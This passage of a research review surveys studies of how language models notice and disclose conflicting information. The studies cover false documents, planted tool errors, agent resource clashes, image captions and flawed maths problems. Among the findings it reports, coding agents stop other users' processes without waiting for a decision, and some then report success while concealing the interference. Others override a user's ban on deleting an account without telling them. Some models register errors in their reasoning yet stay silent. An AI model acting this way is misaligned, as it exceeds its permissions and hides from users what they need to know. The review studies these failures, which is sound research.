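A model has more reason to tell the user about a conflict when the user has unknowingly given it a false document. In November 2026, Luo, Rath and colleagues studied this situation in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* with five models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

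A model can't detect that a document contradicts a fact it hasn't learned, so Luo and colleagues first tested which facts the models had learned. They started with 150 advanced multiple-choice questions on health, economics and psychology. A screening model kept the 142 that had a wrong answer plausible enough for a credible document to argue for it. The five models then answered these questions several times with no document, and Luo and colleagues kept the 86 that every model got right at least 80% of the time.

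This check rules out ignorance as the main reason models do not mention the error. It does not prove that a model could spot the error unaided, because picking the right answer from a list is easier than noticing that an article lacks it.

Next, a model wrote a passage supporting the chosen wrong answer, with no label showing that the answer was wrong. The passage was then turned into a short social media post, an encyclopedia-style article and a formal paper. Luo and colleagues produced matching documents for the correct answers as a control. For each topic, they also wrote a low-stakes request, which used the document for something informal, such as personal notes, and a high-stakes request, which used it for something other people would rely on.

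One question concerns an 18-year-old with a stab wound to the chest. He has very low blood pressure, swollen neck veins, normal breath sounds and no audible heartbeat. The correct next step is pericardiocentesis, which drains fluid from around the heart. The false documents recommend thoracentesis, which drains the space around the lungs. To explain away the normal breath sounds, the encyclopedia-style version claims they can persist early on and cites a trauma manual. The user wants help expanding study notes in the low-stakes request and updating an emergency department's trauma protocol in the high-stakes one.

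### How often the five models flagged the false claim

Luo and colleagues first put the encyclopedia-style article in front of the original multiple-choice question and asked for two to four sentences of justification followed by an answer. They also included questions from two older test sets, ConflictQA and FaithEval. About a third of the justifications flagged the conflict.

Models chose the document's answer more often than the correct one on every set except FaithEval, whose false claims are more obvious. The psychology documents misled models most often, and models flagged them least often.

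The prompt did not specify whether to answer from the article or from general knowledge. A model could reasonably have treated the exercise as a reading test, where the article's answer would be correct. This justifies giving that answer more than it justifies failing to mention that the answer is false.

GPT-5.4 flagged conflicts much more often than the other four models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 relied on their training knowledge most often, while Gemini 3.5 Flash behaved more like the two open-weight models, Qwen and DeepSeek. All three flagged the conflict substantially more often in their reasoning traces than in their justifications. In ordinary use, many people would see only the answer, so they wouldn't know that the model had flagged a conflict.

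Claude Sonnet 5 showed the reverse pattern, flagging far more conflicts in its justifications than in its reasoning traces. If a trace doesn't mention a conflict, that is therefore weak evidence that the model missed it. The model may have recognised the conflict only while writing the answer, or the trace may be incomplete.

### The same documents in realistic tasks

Luo and colleagues then gave the models the documents together with the low-stakes and high-stakes requests. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 again flagged the most conflicts. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the false claim more often than any other model. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often, especially when the stakes were high, but was less likely to flag the conflict when it did the task.

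The researchers expected a careful model to do fewer tasks as asked, and to flag more conflicts, when an error could do more harm. None of the five models did this consistently. Only GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were less willing to do high-stakes tasks, and higher stakes barely changed how often models flagged conflicts. Formal documents also made it harder for a reader to tell which claims in an answer came from the document and which came from the model's own knowledge.

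Some of the responses classed as refusals were still useful. Luo and colleagues read 74 refusals and found only nine with no output. About 60% came from concerns about clinical accuracy. Many offered an alternative, such as a corrected version of the text, and some included a revised draft.

The models flagged false documents much less often when the documents seemed plausible. The five models rated each encyclopedia-style document from 0 (scientifically impossible) to 3 (already true). On high-stakes tasks, flagging fell from nearly 100% for the least plausible documents to about 25% for the most plausible. Models are therefore least likely to warn users about the errors that users would have most trouble finding themselves.

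This relationship is partly built into the measure. A model that gives a false document a 3 has accepted the false claim, which helps explain why models seldom flag such documents. Ratings from medical or economic experts would give a more independent measure of plausibility.

Models do not always flag conflicts correctly. They sometimes reported a conflict in the control documents, which were based on the right answer, although much less often than in the false ones. Some of these reports may have been justified, because the model that wrote the documents could have introduced errors.

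### Silent and flagged adoption

Luo and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can repeat a false claim. In silent adoption, it follows the document and gives no sign of a conflict. In flagged adoption, it mentions the conflict and follows the document anyway. Silent adoption was more common on the multiple-choice questions. Flagged adoption was most visible in Gemini and Qwen. In all five models, answers that flagged the conflict were much more likely to be correct.

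Flagged adoption and silent adoption both leave the user with a wrong answer, but only flagged adoption gives the user a reason to check it.

Luo and colleagues sorted the answers by what the visible justification contained, so their results don't quite support their description of silent adoption as a failure to register the conflict. Some of the silent answers from Gemini and the open-weight models probably followed a reasoning trace that did mention the conflict. In those cases the model failed to disclose a conflict it had already detected, so better detection would not fix the problem.

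Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of failure more directly in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They planted errors in the search results and calculations that 14 models received from their tools. For example, an altered search result might name the former chancellor Olaf Scholz as Germany's current leader. When a model used the planted error in its final answer, it warned the user only 4.2% of the time. One model, Muse Glimmer-30B, accounted for most of the warnings, and without it the rate was 1.5%.

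The reasoning often told a different story. The table covers only runs in which the model went on to give the planted wrong answer.

| Model | Reasoning mentioned a conflict, search | Reasoning mentioned a conflict, calculation | Reasoning included the correct value, calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Think | 59.3% | 96.0% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Think | 49.9% | 87.9% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62.8% | 66.7% | 0.0% |
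| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 18.1% | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 9.4% | 13.8% | 0.4% |

In most of their wrong calculations, the two Qwen models wrote down the correct number and then reported the other one. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mentioned a conflict in its reasoning during a search task, it never warned the user in its final answer. The low figures for the GPT models are harder to interpret because OpenAI and Google provide only summaries of the reasoning, which can leave out a passing doubt.

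### Agents that act on a conflict

An agent can do more damage by staying silent, because it may settle the conflict with an action that nobody can undo. *CLASHBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in the coding tools Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode on conflicts between the user's task and another task already running on the same system. In one case, the user wanted to train a model on a graphics chip whose memory another program was using. The agents were technically able to stop the other program, but it was unclear who owned it or whether they were allowed to stop it.

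Agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs. They deliberately interfered with the other task in 68.5% of those runs, compared with 36.1% of the rest. An agent usually has to find out what is blocking its task before it can remove the obstacle, so this difference does not mean that recognising a conflict makes an agent more reckless.

When the agent told the user about the conflict, it usually did not wait for an answer. It interfered before the user could decide in 65.6% of these runs and stopped to let the user decide in 19.4%. A benchmark that gave credit for any mention of a conflict would count many runs with interference as successes.

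Xie and colleagues also checked the final answers from runs in which an agent deliberately interfered with another task, broke it and completed its own. In 31.9% of these runs, the agent reported success without mentioning the conflict or the interference. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol shut down a working model server to free memory for a training job. Its final message gave the training results, the memory in use and the location of the files, but did not mention the server.

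The other two-thirds may not have given a full account, since a phrase like "freed the occupied resource" counted as disclosure. Xie and colleagues call the omissions "deceptive concealment", but their criteria cover only what the agent left out. An agent summarising a long job might have treated the interference as routine cleanup and omitted it for that reason.

Adding an instruction to avoid affecting existing work raised recognition by only 1.2 percentage points, and the share of runs in which the agent left the decision to the user by 4.9 points. Among successful takeovers, about a third of final answers still mentioned nothing.

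*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) found even less disclosure when an agent's stored memory of a user conflicted with a developer's instruction file. For example, the two might give different addresses for deploying software. Across 1,383 runs with three open-weight models, the agent disclosed nothing in 89.0%, mentioned the conflict or justified its choice in 5.1%, and stopped to ask in 5.9%. The runs were classified by a keyword rule, which may have missed some unusual phrasing.

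Much of the silence came from models acting through tool calls, which they made without any accompanying text 98.8% of the time. The runs appear to end with that call, so they may not show what the agent would have told the user after seeing the result. But by then the software would already be at one of the two addresses.

Pandey also tested a rule that the developer's file always takes priority. The rule gave the models a way to settle the conflict, but it made gpt-oss-20b, the model that asked most often, less likely to ask. The effect was greatest when the user's memory banned an irreversible action that the file required, such as deleting an account. The model sided with the file in 28% of these cases without the rule and 90% with it. Whenever it called a tool, it overrode the user's ban without sending them any message.

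### When to tell the user

He and colleagues think the best response to a contradictory request is to ask for clarification, because this leaves the choice to the user. Pandey argues that whichever side the model picks, telling the user about the conflict is better than saying nothing, because the user can then correct the outcome. Both arguments are strongest when the user would not otherwise notice the conflict.

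The main argument against always speaking up is the cost of false alarms. Suppose that a share b of requests contain a conflict. A checking prompt raises the share of conflicts that a model mentions by g, but also causes needless questions on a share f of clean requests. If an unreported conflict costs the user L and a needless question costs c, the prompt is worth using when:

b × g × L > (1 − b) × f × c

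For GPT-4o in He and colleagues' test, g was 94 percentage points and f was 40%. If one request in twenty contains a conflict, the prompt is worthwhile for GPT-4o only if an unreported conflict is at least eight times as bad for the user as a needless question. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, it must be about five times as bad. If half of all requests contain a conflict, as in the test, the prompt is worthwhile for GPT-4o even when an unreported conflict is only half as bad as a needless question. This calculation leaves out the time users spend answering justified questions.

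A user who gets an email of the wrong length can see the problem and try again, so a silent choice may do no more harm than an unnecessary question. An error in an emergency department's protocol could kill a patient, which would justify many false alarms. A fixed rule for every request would therefore be too intrusive in some settings or too permissive in others. The models that Luo and colleagues tested came closer to following a fixed rule than to adapting to the stakes, which hardly affected how often they flagged a conflict.

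A false alarm does less harm when the model raises it in a short note in the answer, because the user still gets the work. GPT-5.4 tends to do the task and correct the claim, which is close to this approach. For an irreversible action, a note afterwards comes too late, and Pandey argues that an agent should follow the more restrictive instruction until the user decides. Waiting has drawbacks too, but the user can usually recover from a delay more easily than from a deleted account.

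Some conflicts don't need a mention, such as the disagreement about Korean pepper powder in Cheng and colleagues' test, which did not change the answer. If a model reported every such difference, users would be more likely to overlook the important warnings.

Prompts that make a model more suspicious can also reduce its accuracy when tool results are correct. Yang and colleagues told six models to compare tool results with what they already knew. The share of search answers that repeated a planted error fell from 75.4% to 67.6%, but accuracy with correct search results also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%. When told to report conflicts and explain the basis for their answers, the models repeated the error 72.0% of the time, and accuracy fell less, to 93.3%. Telling them to check conflicting results with further tool calls reduced repeated errors to 70.0% and left accuracy unchanged.

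## Proprietary and open-weight models compared, and the effect of model size

He and colleagues tested models on contradictory requests and concluded that most proprietary models detect conflicts well and that DeepSeek-R1 is the only open-weight model that does. Their published F1 scores average 80.9% for the seven proprietary models and 57.9% for the eleven open-weight ones. But five of the open-weight models have 3 billion parameters or fewer, and the proprietary models are probably all much larger. Without those five, the open-weight average rises to 72.0%, and the gap shrinks from 23 points to 9.

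The table below lists the main comparisons across studies, most of them from earlier sections. *CLASH*, a 2025 benchmark by Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko, tests models on captions that contradict photographs. It is unrelated to the 2026 test of the same name that inserts clauses into policy documents. The last two rows cover related skills rather than conflict detection itself. They are included because those tests cover some of the newest large open-weight models. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, asked models to identify errors in scientific citations. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-weight models, measured what share of a set of issues each model found.

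The last column relies partly on where each proprietary model stands in its developer's range, since few have a published size.

| Study | Task and score | Proprietary model | Open-weight model | Similar size and age? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Two conflicting passages, F1 | Claude 3 Sonnet (2024): 84.7% | Llama 3 70B (2024): 84.7% | Roughly |
| Gokul and colleagues | Conflicts in a set of documents, better F1 of two prompts | Claude 3 Sonnet (2024): 71.0% | Llama 3.3 70B (2024): 67.6% | Roughly |
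| He and colleagues | Contradictory requests, average F1 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet (2025): 87.3% | DeepSeek-R1 (2025): 91.5% | Roughly |
| He and colleagues | Contradictory requests, average F1 | GPT-4o-mini (2024): 83.6% | Qwen2.5-14B (2024): 75.8% | Roughly |
| Cattan and colleagues | Type of disagreement in search results, accuracy | GPT-4o (2024): 59.2% | Qwen 2.5 72B (2024): 53.1% | Roughly |
| *CLASH* | Caption contradicts photograph, share detected | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025): 91.6% | Qwen3-VL 8B (2025): 20.5% | Age only |
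| *CLASH* | Caption contradicts photograph, share detected | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (2025): 20.9% | Qwen3-VL 8B (2025): 20.5% | Roughly |
| Kariyappa and Suh | User contradicts system prompt, share detected (false alarms) | GPT-5.3 (2026): 99.4% (2.4%) | Gemma-4-31B-IT (2026): 99.6% (0.2%) | Age only |
| Liu and colleagues | Type of citation error, macro-F1 | GPT-6.1 Sol (2026): 59.1% | Qwen3.5 397B (2026): 60.1% | Roughly |
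| *K2-Horizon* | Share of issues found | GPT-6 Astra (2026): 77.4% | GLM-5.3 (2026): 51.5% | Roughly |

Eight rows of the table compare models of roughly similar size and age. In seven of them, the two scores are within eight points of each other, and the open-weight model leads in two of those. In the eighth, GPT-6 Astra scores 26 points higher than the best open-weight model in *K2-Horizon*. The largest gap in the table, 71 points, is between Google's top model of 2025 and an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters.

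### Captions that contradict a photograph

That 71-point gap on *CLASH* is the most striking evidence for a proprietary advantage. Each item in the test starts with an everyday photograph and its caption. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed one detail of the caption, either an object or a measurable attribute such as a colour or number, and wrote a question about that detail. For example, the white cat in "a fluffy white cat sitting on a red couch" becomes black, and the question is what colour the cat is. Human annotators checked the 1,289 test items, of which 655 change an object and 634 an attribute.

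The models answered every question in two formats. In the open-ended format, they wrote a short answer. In the multiple-choice format, they chose among the photograph's answer, the caption's answer, a plausible answer found in neither, and "Conflicting information – cannot answer". The test measures prompted detection, because both prompts specified the reply to give if the photograph and caption contradicted each other, although Popordanoska and colleagues describe the detection as spontaneous.

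| Model | Conflicts detected, open-ended | Conflicts detected, multiple choice | Chose photograph's answer, multiple choice | Chose caption's answer, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.6% | 88.5% | 2.9% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5 | 81.2% | 86.8% | 1.1% | 10.7% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 39.9% | 13.6% | 69.6% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 20.9% | 7.5% | 75.0% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 20.5% | 7.1% | 77.0% | 14.2% |
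| Qwen3-VL 30B | 19.8% | 3.8% | 81.5% | 12.8% |
| InternVL 1.5 | 18.8% | 16.7% | 25.5% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 17.1% | 7.8% | 71.4% | 18.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.0% | 0.1% | 32.3% | 44.7% |

The first four models are proprietary and the rest are open-weight. The largest gap is between the two flagship models and all the others. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did about as well as the best open-weight models on open-ended questions, and InternVL 1.5 beat both small proprietary models on multiple choice. GPT-4.1 Mini did clearly better than the open-weight models on open-ended questions but lost most of that lead on multiple choice.

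GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are also reasoning models, while the Qwen versions tested answer without a reasoning trace. The largest open-weight model had 32 billion parameters, and several dated from 2023. The test therefore compares the best proprietary models of 2025 with open-weight models that were smaller, often older and not trained to reason.

InstructBLIP, an open-weight model from 2023, seems to be an exception. It chose the conflict option for 63.9% of the multiple-choice items. But in a second run that included unaltered captions, it answered only 42.7% of the questions about those captions correctly, compared with 92.5% for InternVL 1.5. Its high detection rate therefore probably comes partly from reporting conflicts too readily. Popordanoska and colleagues published this check only for open-weight models, so the false alarm rates of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are unknown.

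### Trusting the caption or the photograph

When older open-weight models missed a conflict, they tended to give the caption's answer. On open-ended questions, mPLUG-Owl-2 repeated the caption's answer 97.0% of the time. LLaVA-1.5 did so 62.1% of the time and gave the photograph's answer 34.7% of the time. Newer open-weight models tend to give the photograph's answer instead. Qwen2-VL was roughly balanced on multiple choice, but the Qwen3-VL models chose the photograph's answer about 80% of the time. The small proprietary models also gave the photograph's answer more often. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed few conflicts, but usually gave the caption's answer when they missed one.

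This shift towards the photograph did not make the Qwen models good at detecting conflicts. A model can answer correctly from the image without reporting that the caption is wrong. In ordinary use that may be the better of the two errors, but anyone relying on the caption would not learn about the mistake.

Text can also mislead much larger models when it is part of the image. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) altered signs in photographs and asked 20 models where each photograph was taken. The models came from seven providers and included large open-weight ones such as Qwen3-VL-235B and Kimi-K2.5. Signs that pointed to the wrong place raised the median error from 282 to 1,347 kilometres. On average, every model's guesses moved towards the false location, and between 6.5% and 20.1% of guesses landed within 50 kilometres of it. The prompt asked for coordinates without any reasoning,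 so the results show which evidence the models followed but not whether they noticed the conflict.

Models may miss some conflicts in *CLASH* because they misread the image, rather than because they fail to compare it with the caption. For example, a model that miscounts the objects in a photograph may not detect that the caption gives the wrong number. In open-ended answers, GPT-4.1 Mini detected 66.2% of conflicts about colour but only 3.4% of those about number. Even GPT-5 detected 93.5% of colour conflicts but only 67.3% of number conflicts. On a separate set of 271 captions that reversed positions, such as left and right, it detected 56.2% of conflicts in open-ended answers.

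### What fine-tuning changed

If open-weight models miss these conflicts because they are too small, extra training should not help much. Popordanoska and colleagues tested this by further training (fine-tuning) two of the weakest models on about 15,000 examples produced by the same process as the test. About half the examples kept the original caption so that the models would not learn to report a conflict every time.

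LLaVA-1.5, with 7 billion parameters, went from detecting none of the conflicts to detecting 76.9%, about four points below GPT-5. Its accuracy on unaltered captions fell only from 92.8% to 91.2%, so it had not simply learned to report a conflict for every caption. mPLUG-Owl-1 improved from 6.6% to 57.5%.

The quality of the examples mattered more than quantity. With about 30,000 unfiltered examples, LLaVA-1.5 detected only 51.8% of conflicts. Filtering removed ambiguous questions, changes that could not be seen in a photograph, and near-synonymous word pairs.

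Fine-tuning does not make a model larger and teaches it little about the world, so LLaVA-1.5 must already have been able to see most of the altered details. It lacked practice at comparing the caption with the photograph and reporting a mismatch. A lack of training data for this task therefore explains part of the gap between open-weight and proprietary models in this test.

It is harder to say how much the training helped, because Gemini 2.5 Flash generated both the training and test captions, with the same kind of one-detail change. A model could learn to check for that change without getting better at finding contradictions in general. After training, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy also fell from 60.8% to 43.9% on OK-VQA, a test of questions about images that require outside knowledge, and from 59.0% to 44.6% on GQA, another test of questions about images. mPLUG-Owl-1 improved on both, perhaps because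 61.6% of its open-ended *CLASH* answers had been unusable before training. Popordanoska and colleagues recommend mixing conflict examples with other training data to avoid such losses.

### One model family at six sizes

The effect of size is easier to see within one family, because the models share a developer, a release period and much of their training. *ConInstruct* tested six sizes of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open-weight family from 2024. The F1 averages below are as published, and the error counts come from the calculation explained earlier.

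| Parameters | Average F1 | False alarms, of 100 clean | Conflicts caught, of 864 | Keyword–phrase conflicts caught, of 100 | Detection rate minus false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 41.8% | 31 | 304 (35%) | 36 | 4 points |
| 1.5 billion | 32.8% | 21 | 208 (24%) | 23 | 3 points |
| 3 billion | 53.2% | 41 | 451 (52%) | 53 | 11 points |
| 7 billion | 57.9% | 7 | 390 (45%) | 28 | 38 points |
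| 14 billion | 75.8% | 6 | 574 (66%) | 43 | 60 points |
| 32 billion | 74.1% | 2 | 549 (64%) | 25 | 62 points |

The last column shows how well a model separates conflicting requests from clean ones. A model that guesses gets about zero, however often it answers "yes", and a perfect detector gets 100. With F1, a model can score above zero by guessing, as the always-yes detector showed.

The two smallest models performed close to chance, flagging conflicting requests only three or four percentage points more often than clean ones. The 0.5-billion-parameter model had a higher F1 than the 1.5-billion-parameter model mainly because it answered "yes" more often.

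Between 3 and 7 billion parameters, the model's false alarm rate fell from 41 to 7 while its detection rate fell much less, so the difference between the two rates more than tripled. The F1 score understates this change, rising by less than five points. He et al. also put the threshold for usable detection at about 7 billion parameters.

F1 drops slightly between 14 and 32 billion parameters because the larger model reports conflicts less readily. It raised 2 false alarms instead of 6 and caught 25 fewer conflicts overall. It caught more of the conflicts between two requirements of the same kind, 434 of 600 compared with 423, but its detections of conflicts between different kinds of requirement fell from 151 of 264 to 115. Half of that decrease came from keyword rules that clashed with a required phrase, where detections fell from 43 to 25.

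The difference of four false alarms in 100 requests is small and could be due to chance. The 18-point fall on keyword–phrase conflicts is less likely to be. The larger model may be better at finding a reading that reconciles the two requirements, or its training may have made it less likely to object. The scores cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The 32-billion-parameter model, which is more cautious about flagging conflicts, could be the better choice in practice. If one request in twenty contained a conflict and both models had the same detection and false-alarm rates as in the test, about 63% of the larger model's warnings would be correct, compared with 37% for the 14-billion-parameter model. However, the larger model would miss slightly more conflicts.

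### Where size stops helping

In other model families, detection doesn't rise steadily with size. On multiple-choice questions in *CLASH*, Qwen2.5-VL improved from 7.8% at 7 billion parameters to 16.1% at 32 billion, while Qwen3-VL fell from 7.1% at 8 billion to 3.8% at 30 billion. But the 30-billion model uses only about 3 billion parameters for each word it produces, so by that measure it is smaller than the 8-billion model.

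Results from proprietary families suggest that greater size can add little once a model is good enough. Claude 3.5 Haiku was Anthropic's smaller, cheaper alternative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but each caught 742 of the 864 conflicts in *ConInstruct*, by the same calculation as for Qwen. Haiku raised 14 false alarms and Sonnet raised 9.

A larger model may be no better at detecting contradictions if it mistakes the task for a different one. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested 16 open-weight models on chains of logical statements, some of which contained a contradiction. All five instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests but not to reason at length, scored zero at detecting contradictions, and size made almost no difference. These models probably completed the chain as usual instead of checking whether it was consistent.

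The study also included reasoning models. In the four models where position could be compared, a contradiction was easier to detect near the end of the prompt than near the beginning. A comparison between models of different sizes can therefore depend on where the contradiction appears in the prompt.

### Why the licence explains little

Publishing a model's weights does not directly affect which conflicts the model can detect. Any real difference between proprietary and open-weight models must therefore come from other ways the two groups tend to differ, such as size, age or training.

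In *ConInstruct*, these factors are almost impossible to separate. Ten of the eleven open-weight models have at most 32 billion parameters, date from 2024 and were not trained as reasoning models. The eleventh, DeepSeek-R1, is a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters and had the highest F1 of all 18 models.

The proprietary models also differ greatly from one another. Gemini 1.5 Flash flagged conflicting requests only 8 percentage points more often than clean ones, compared with 27 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 77 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both Gemini models did worse by this measure than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 38 points. The open-weight DeepSeek-R1 scored 84.

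Open-weight models of nearly the same size and age can differ just as much. The table compares three from 2024, with the errors calculated in the same way.

| Model | Average F1 | False alarms, of 100 clean | Conflicts caught, of 864 | Detection rate minus false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.9% | 7 | 390 (45%) | 38 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.9% | 62 | 703 (81%) | 19 points |
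| Ministral 8B | 66.8% | 85 | 820 (95%) | 10 points |

Ranking these models by F1 gives the exact reverse of ranking them by how well they tell conflicting requests from clean ones. The models are similar in size, age and licence, so the differences probably come mostly from training. A study with Ministral as its only open-weight model would suggest that such models routinely flag clean requests as conflicting, while one with Qwen instead would suggest that they miss most conflicts.

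Training also explains an earlier result better than licence does. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, trained to follow an instruction hierarchy, obeyed the operator far more often than the Qwen models that Laddha and colleagues tested. That result concerns how models resolve conflicts rather than whether they detect them, but it shows that a developer can train an open-weight model in much the same way as its proprietary ones.

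Cattan and colleagues' test of search results offers a fairer comparison, because the models are closer in age and the two open-weight ones have 27 and 72 billion parameters. The proprietary models were better at naming the type of disagreement, by 5 to 12 points, but had less of an advantage in answering the questions. With a plain prompt, Qwen 2.5 72B gave a suitable answer 64.2% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 67.2% for GPT-4o. When a single prompt listed the categories and asked for both a category and an answer, Gemma 3 27B did best at 76.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on at 73.6% and GPT-4o at 70.0%.

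These results suggest that a gap remained in 2024 and early 2025 even between fairly similar models, but that it was small enough for a different prompt to reverse. The proprietary models may also have been larger than the open-weight ones.

A model's licence was also almost no help in predicting a different weakness, fabricating academic references. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), the average fabrication rate was 41.3% for the five open-weight models and 42.3% for the five proprietary ones. Within the proprietary group, the rate ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

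### Large open-weight models in 2026

By 2026, an open-weight model could match proprietary ones on at least some direct tests of detection. In Kariyappa and Suh's test of self-checks, Gemma-4-31B-IT did at least as well as GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three models caught at least 98% of the rule conflicts, so a harder test might reveal differences between them.

Liu and colleagues set a harder task and included much larger open-weight models. They collected 1,453 sentences that cite scientific work, each paired with a passage from the cited source. In 504 pairs, the passage supports the sentence. Each of the others contains one of nine kinds of error. For example, a sentence might say that 50% of participants had side effects when the source says 30%, or apply a finding about Twitter to all social media. Only some of the errors are contradictions. In the largest error group, 431 pairs,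 the passage contains nothing that supports the claim.

The models had to choose between "correct" and the nine kinds of error. Liu and colleagues scored them by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare error counts as much as a common one. The scores below were obtained with reasoning switched on.

| Model | Weights | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | Open | 60.1% |
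| GPT-6.1 Sol | Proprietary | 59.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Proprietary | 58.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Open | 51.9% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | Open | 49.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Proprietary | 47.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | Open | 47.2% |

Neither proprietary nor open-weight models have a clear lead. The one-point difference between the top two models means little because some labels are very rare, with only 18 pairs labeled "other" and 25 labeled "partial evidence". Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5 397B and proprietary Qwen 3.6 Plus also have similar scores.

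For conflict detection, recognising that a citation is wrong matters more than naming the type of error. The F1 for the "correct" label ranged from 78% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 86% for Qwen 3.6 Plus. Both models are proprietary, so all the open-weight models fell within the proprietary range. Liu and colleagues also report scores for a choice between correct and incorrect, most of them above 93%. These scores do not fit the other results, because merging the nine error types into one label leaves the F1 for "correct" unchanged. Even with a perfect score on the merged label, the average of the two labels would be at most 93%.

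Larger Qwen models did better, especially at 397 billion parameters, but the three open-weight sizes belong to different generations, so size may not be the only reason. When a citation named the wrong system or place, or garbled a technical term, both large and small models tended to correct the error in their reasoning traces and then judge the corrected sentence. As a result, they may never report the error.

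*K2-Horizon* gives the strongest evidence that a gap remains between the best proprietary and open-weight models. GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of the issues, compared with 51.5% for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model. It found 555 different issues, while all six open-weight models combined found 526. The other proprietary models did not have a similar lead. GPT-5.6 Sol found 54.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 found 53.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash found 21.6%, less than any of the five open-weight models that *K2-Horizon* compares with its own. GPT-6 Astra found 45 of the 47 serious issues and GLM-5.3 found 42, both more than GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5.

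The gap in that test is between one proprietary model and all the rest. Size does not explain the ranking of the open-weight models either. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly four times as many as GLM-5.3, but found slightly fewer issues. The percentages also do not show how many non-existent issues each model reported.

Licence doesn't fully explain which models tell the user about a conflict either. In Luo and colleagues' multiple-choice test, GPT-5.4 differed from both the other proprietary models and the open-weight ones.

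The evidence is most limited for conflicts between text and images, where *CLASH* found the largest gap but tested no open-weight model above 32 billion parameters. *COHERENCE* (2026) tests a related skill, matching details in text to the right images in a long document. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 clearly outperformed most open-weight models, although the Qwen3.5 series and Kimi K2.5 had become competitive. Large open-weight models would therefore probably score well above the 20% reported on *CLASH* in 2025, but might still trail the best proprietary ones.

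## The effect of reasoning training

Some reasoning models report faulty questions less often than similar models that answer directly, even though working through a request first seems likely to help them find conflicts. The best explanation so far is that a reasoning trace helps a model notice problems, but training that rewards only correct answers discourages it from reporting them.

### Why reasoning could help or hurt

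A model that answers directly may commit to one requirement before comparing it with the rest. With a reasoning trace, the model can first list the requirements, compare them, work out what they imply and recheck any that don't fit. This can take a lot of text, since ten requirements make 45 pairs. If the model finds a clash, it can still change its plan because it hasn't started the answer.

Reasoning training may have the opposite effect. Developers usually use reinforcement learning, rewarding a model when its final answer to a problem matches the known one. If every training problem has a correct answer, the model never earns a reward for saying that a question is faulty, but it sometimes earns one for guessing. It may therefore learn to give an answer even when its reasoning trace shows that the question has none.

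Both effects could occur in the same model, which would then detect more conflicts but disclose fewer of them.

### Mathematics problems with planted flaws

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, introduced PCBench, a set of 1,200 flawed mathematics problems. They used GPT-4.1 to plant flaws in sound problems at three levels of difficulty, from school word problems to competition mathematics. Each level has 100 problems with each of four kinds of flaw:

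- **Contradictory premise.** A new statement directly contradicts an existing one.
- **Contradictory inference.** A new statement contradicts something that follows from several others.
- **Flawed solution.** The problem comes with a partial solution that contains a mistake, and the model has to continue from it.
- **Distracting question.** A worked solution contains mistakes, and the model then has to answer a related question that does not ask about them.

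In one example, a library has 50 books. Half are in English, 10% are in German and the rest are in Spanish, but a later sentence gives the German share as 20%. The model is asked how many are in Spanish. The answer is 20 if 10% are in German and 15 if 20% are. To get credit, the model has to point out the contradiction rather than just answer "20", but it may then choose a figure and finish the calculation.

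Li and colleagues gave 15 models the sound version of each problem, the flawed version, and the flawed version with an instruction to check for errors. One of the 15, o3-mini, also judged whether each answer identified the flaw. Without the instruction, the seven ordinary models reported 25.3% of flaws on average and the eight reasoning models reported 25.9%. The instruction raised these averages to 63.5% and 68.8%.

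### Related models with and without reasoning

Those averages conceal opposite effects in different model families. The table shows the share of flaws that related models reported.

| Models | Unprompted, without reasoning | Unprompted, with reasoning | Told to check, without reasoning | Told to check, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 20.6% | 26.8% | 59.9% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 24.8% | 32.4% | 61.8% | 60.5% |
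| Qwen3 235B | 24.7% | 35.3% | 70.0% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 40.5% | 19.6% | 68.8% | 67.7% |

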